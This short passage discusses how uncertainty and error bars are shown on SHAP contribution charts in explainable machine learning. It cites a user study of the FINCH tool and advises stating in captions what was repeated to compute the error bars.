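The uncertainty that helped in the salary experiment was about the model's predictions, not the contribution scores. Collaris and colleagues tested charts without error bars, although SHAP values are usually estimates. They suggest adding the uncertainty in these estimates in future work.

Readers may not know what an error bar refers to. The participants in a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that plots how features interact, all had a lot of experience with machine learning, but the word "uncertainty" still confused them at first. One thought it referred to the model's prediction, though they eventually understood the display. An error bar on a contribution score could be even more ambiguous, because its meaning depends on what the analyst repeated to calculate it. The analyst should therefore state in the caption what was repeated.
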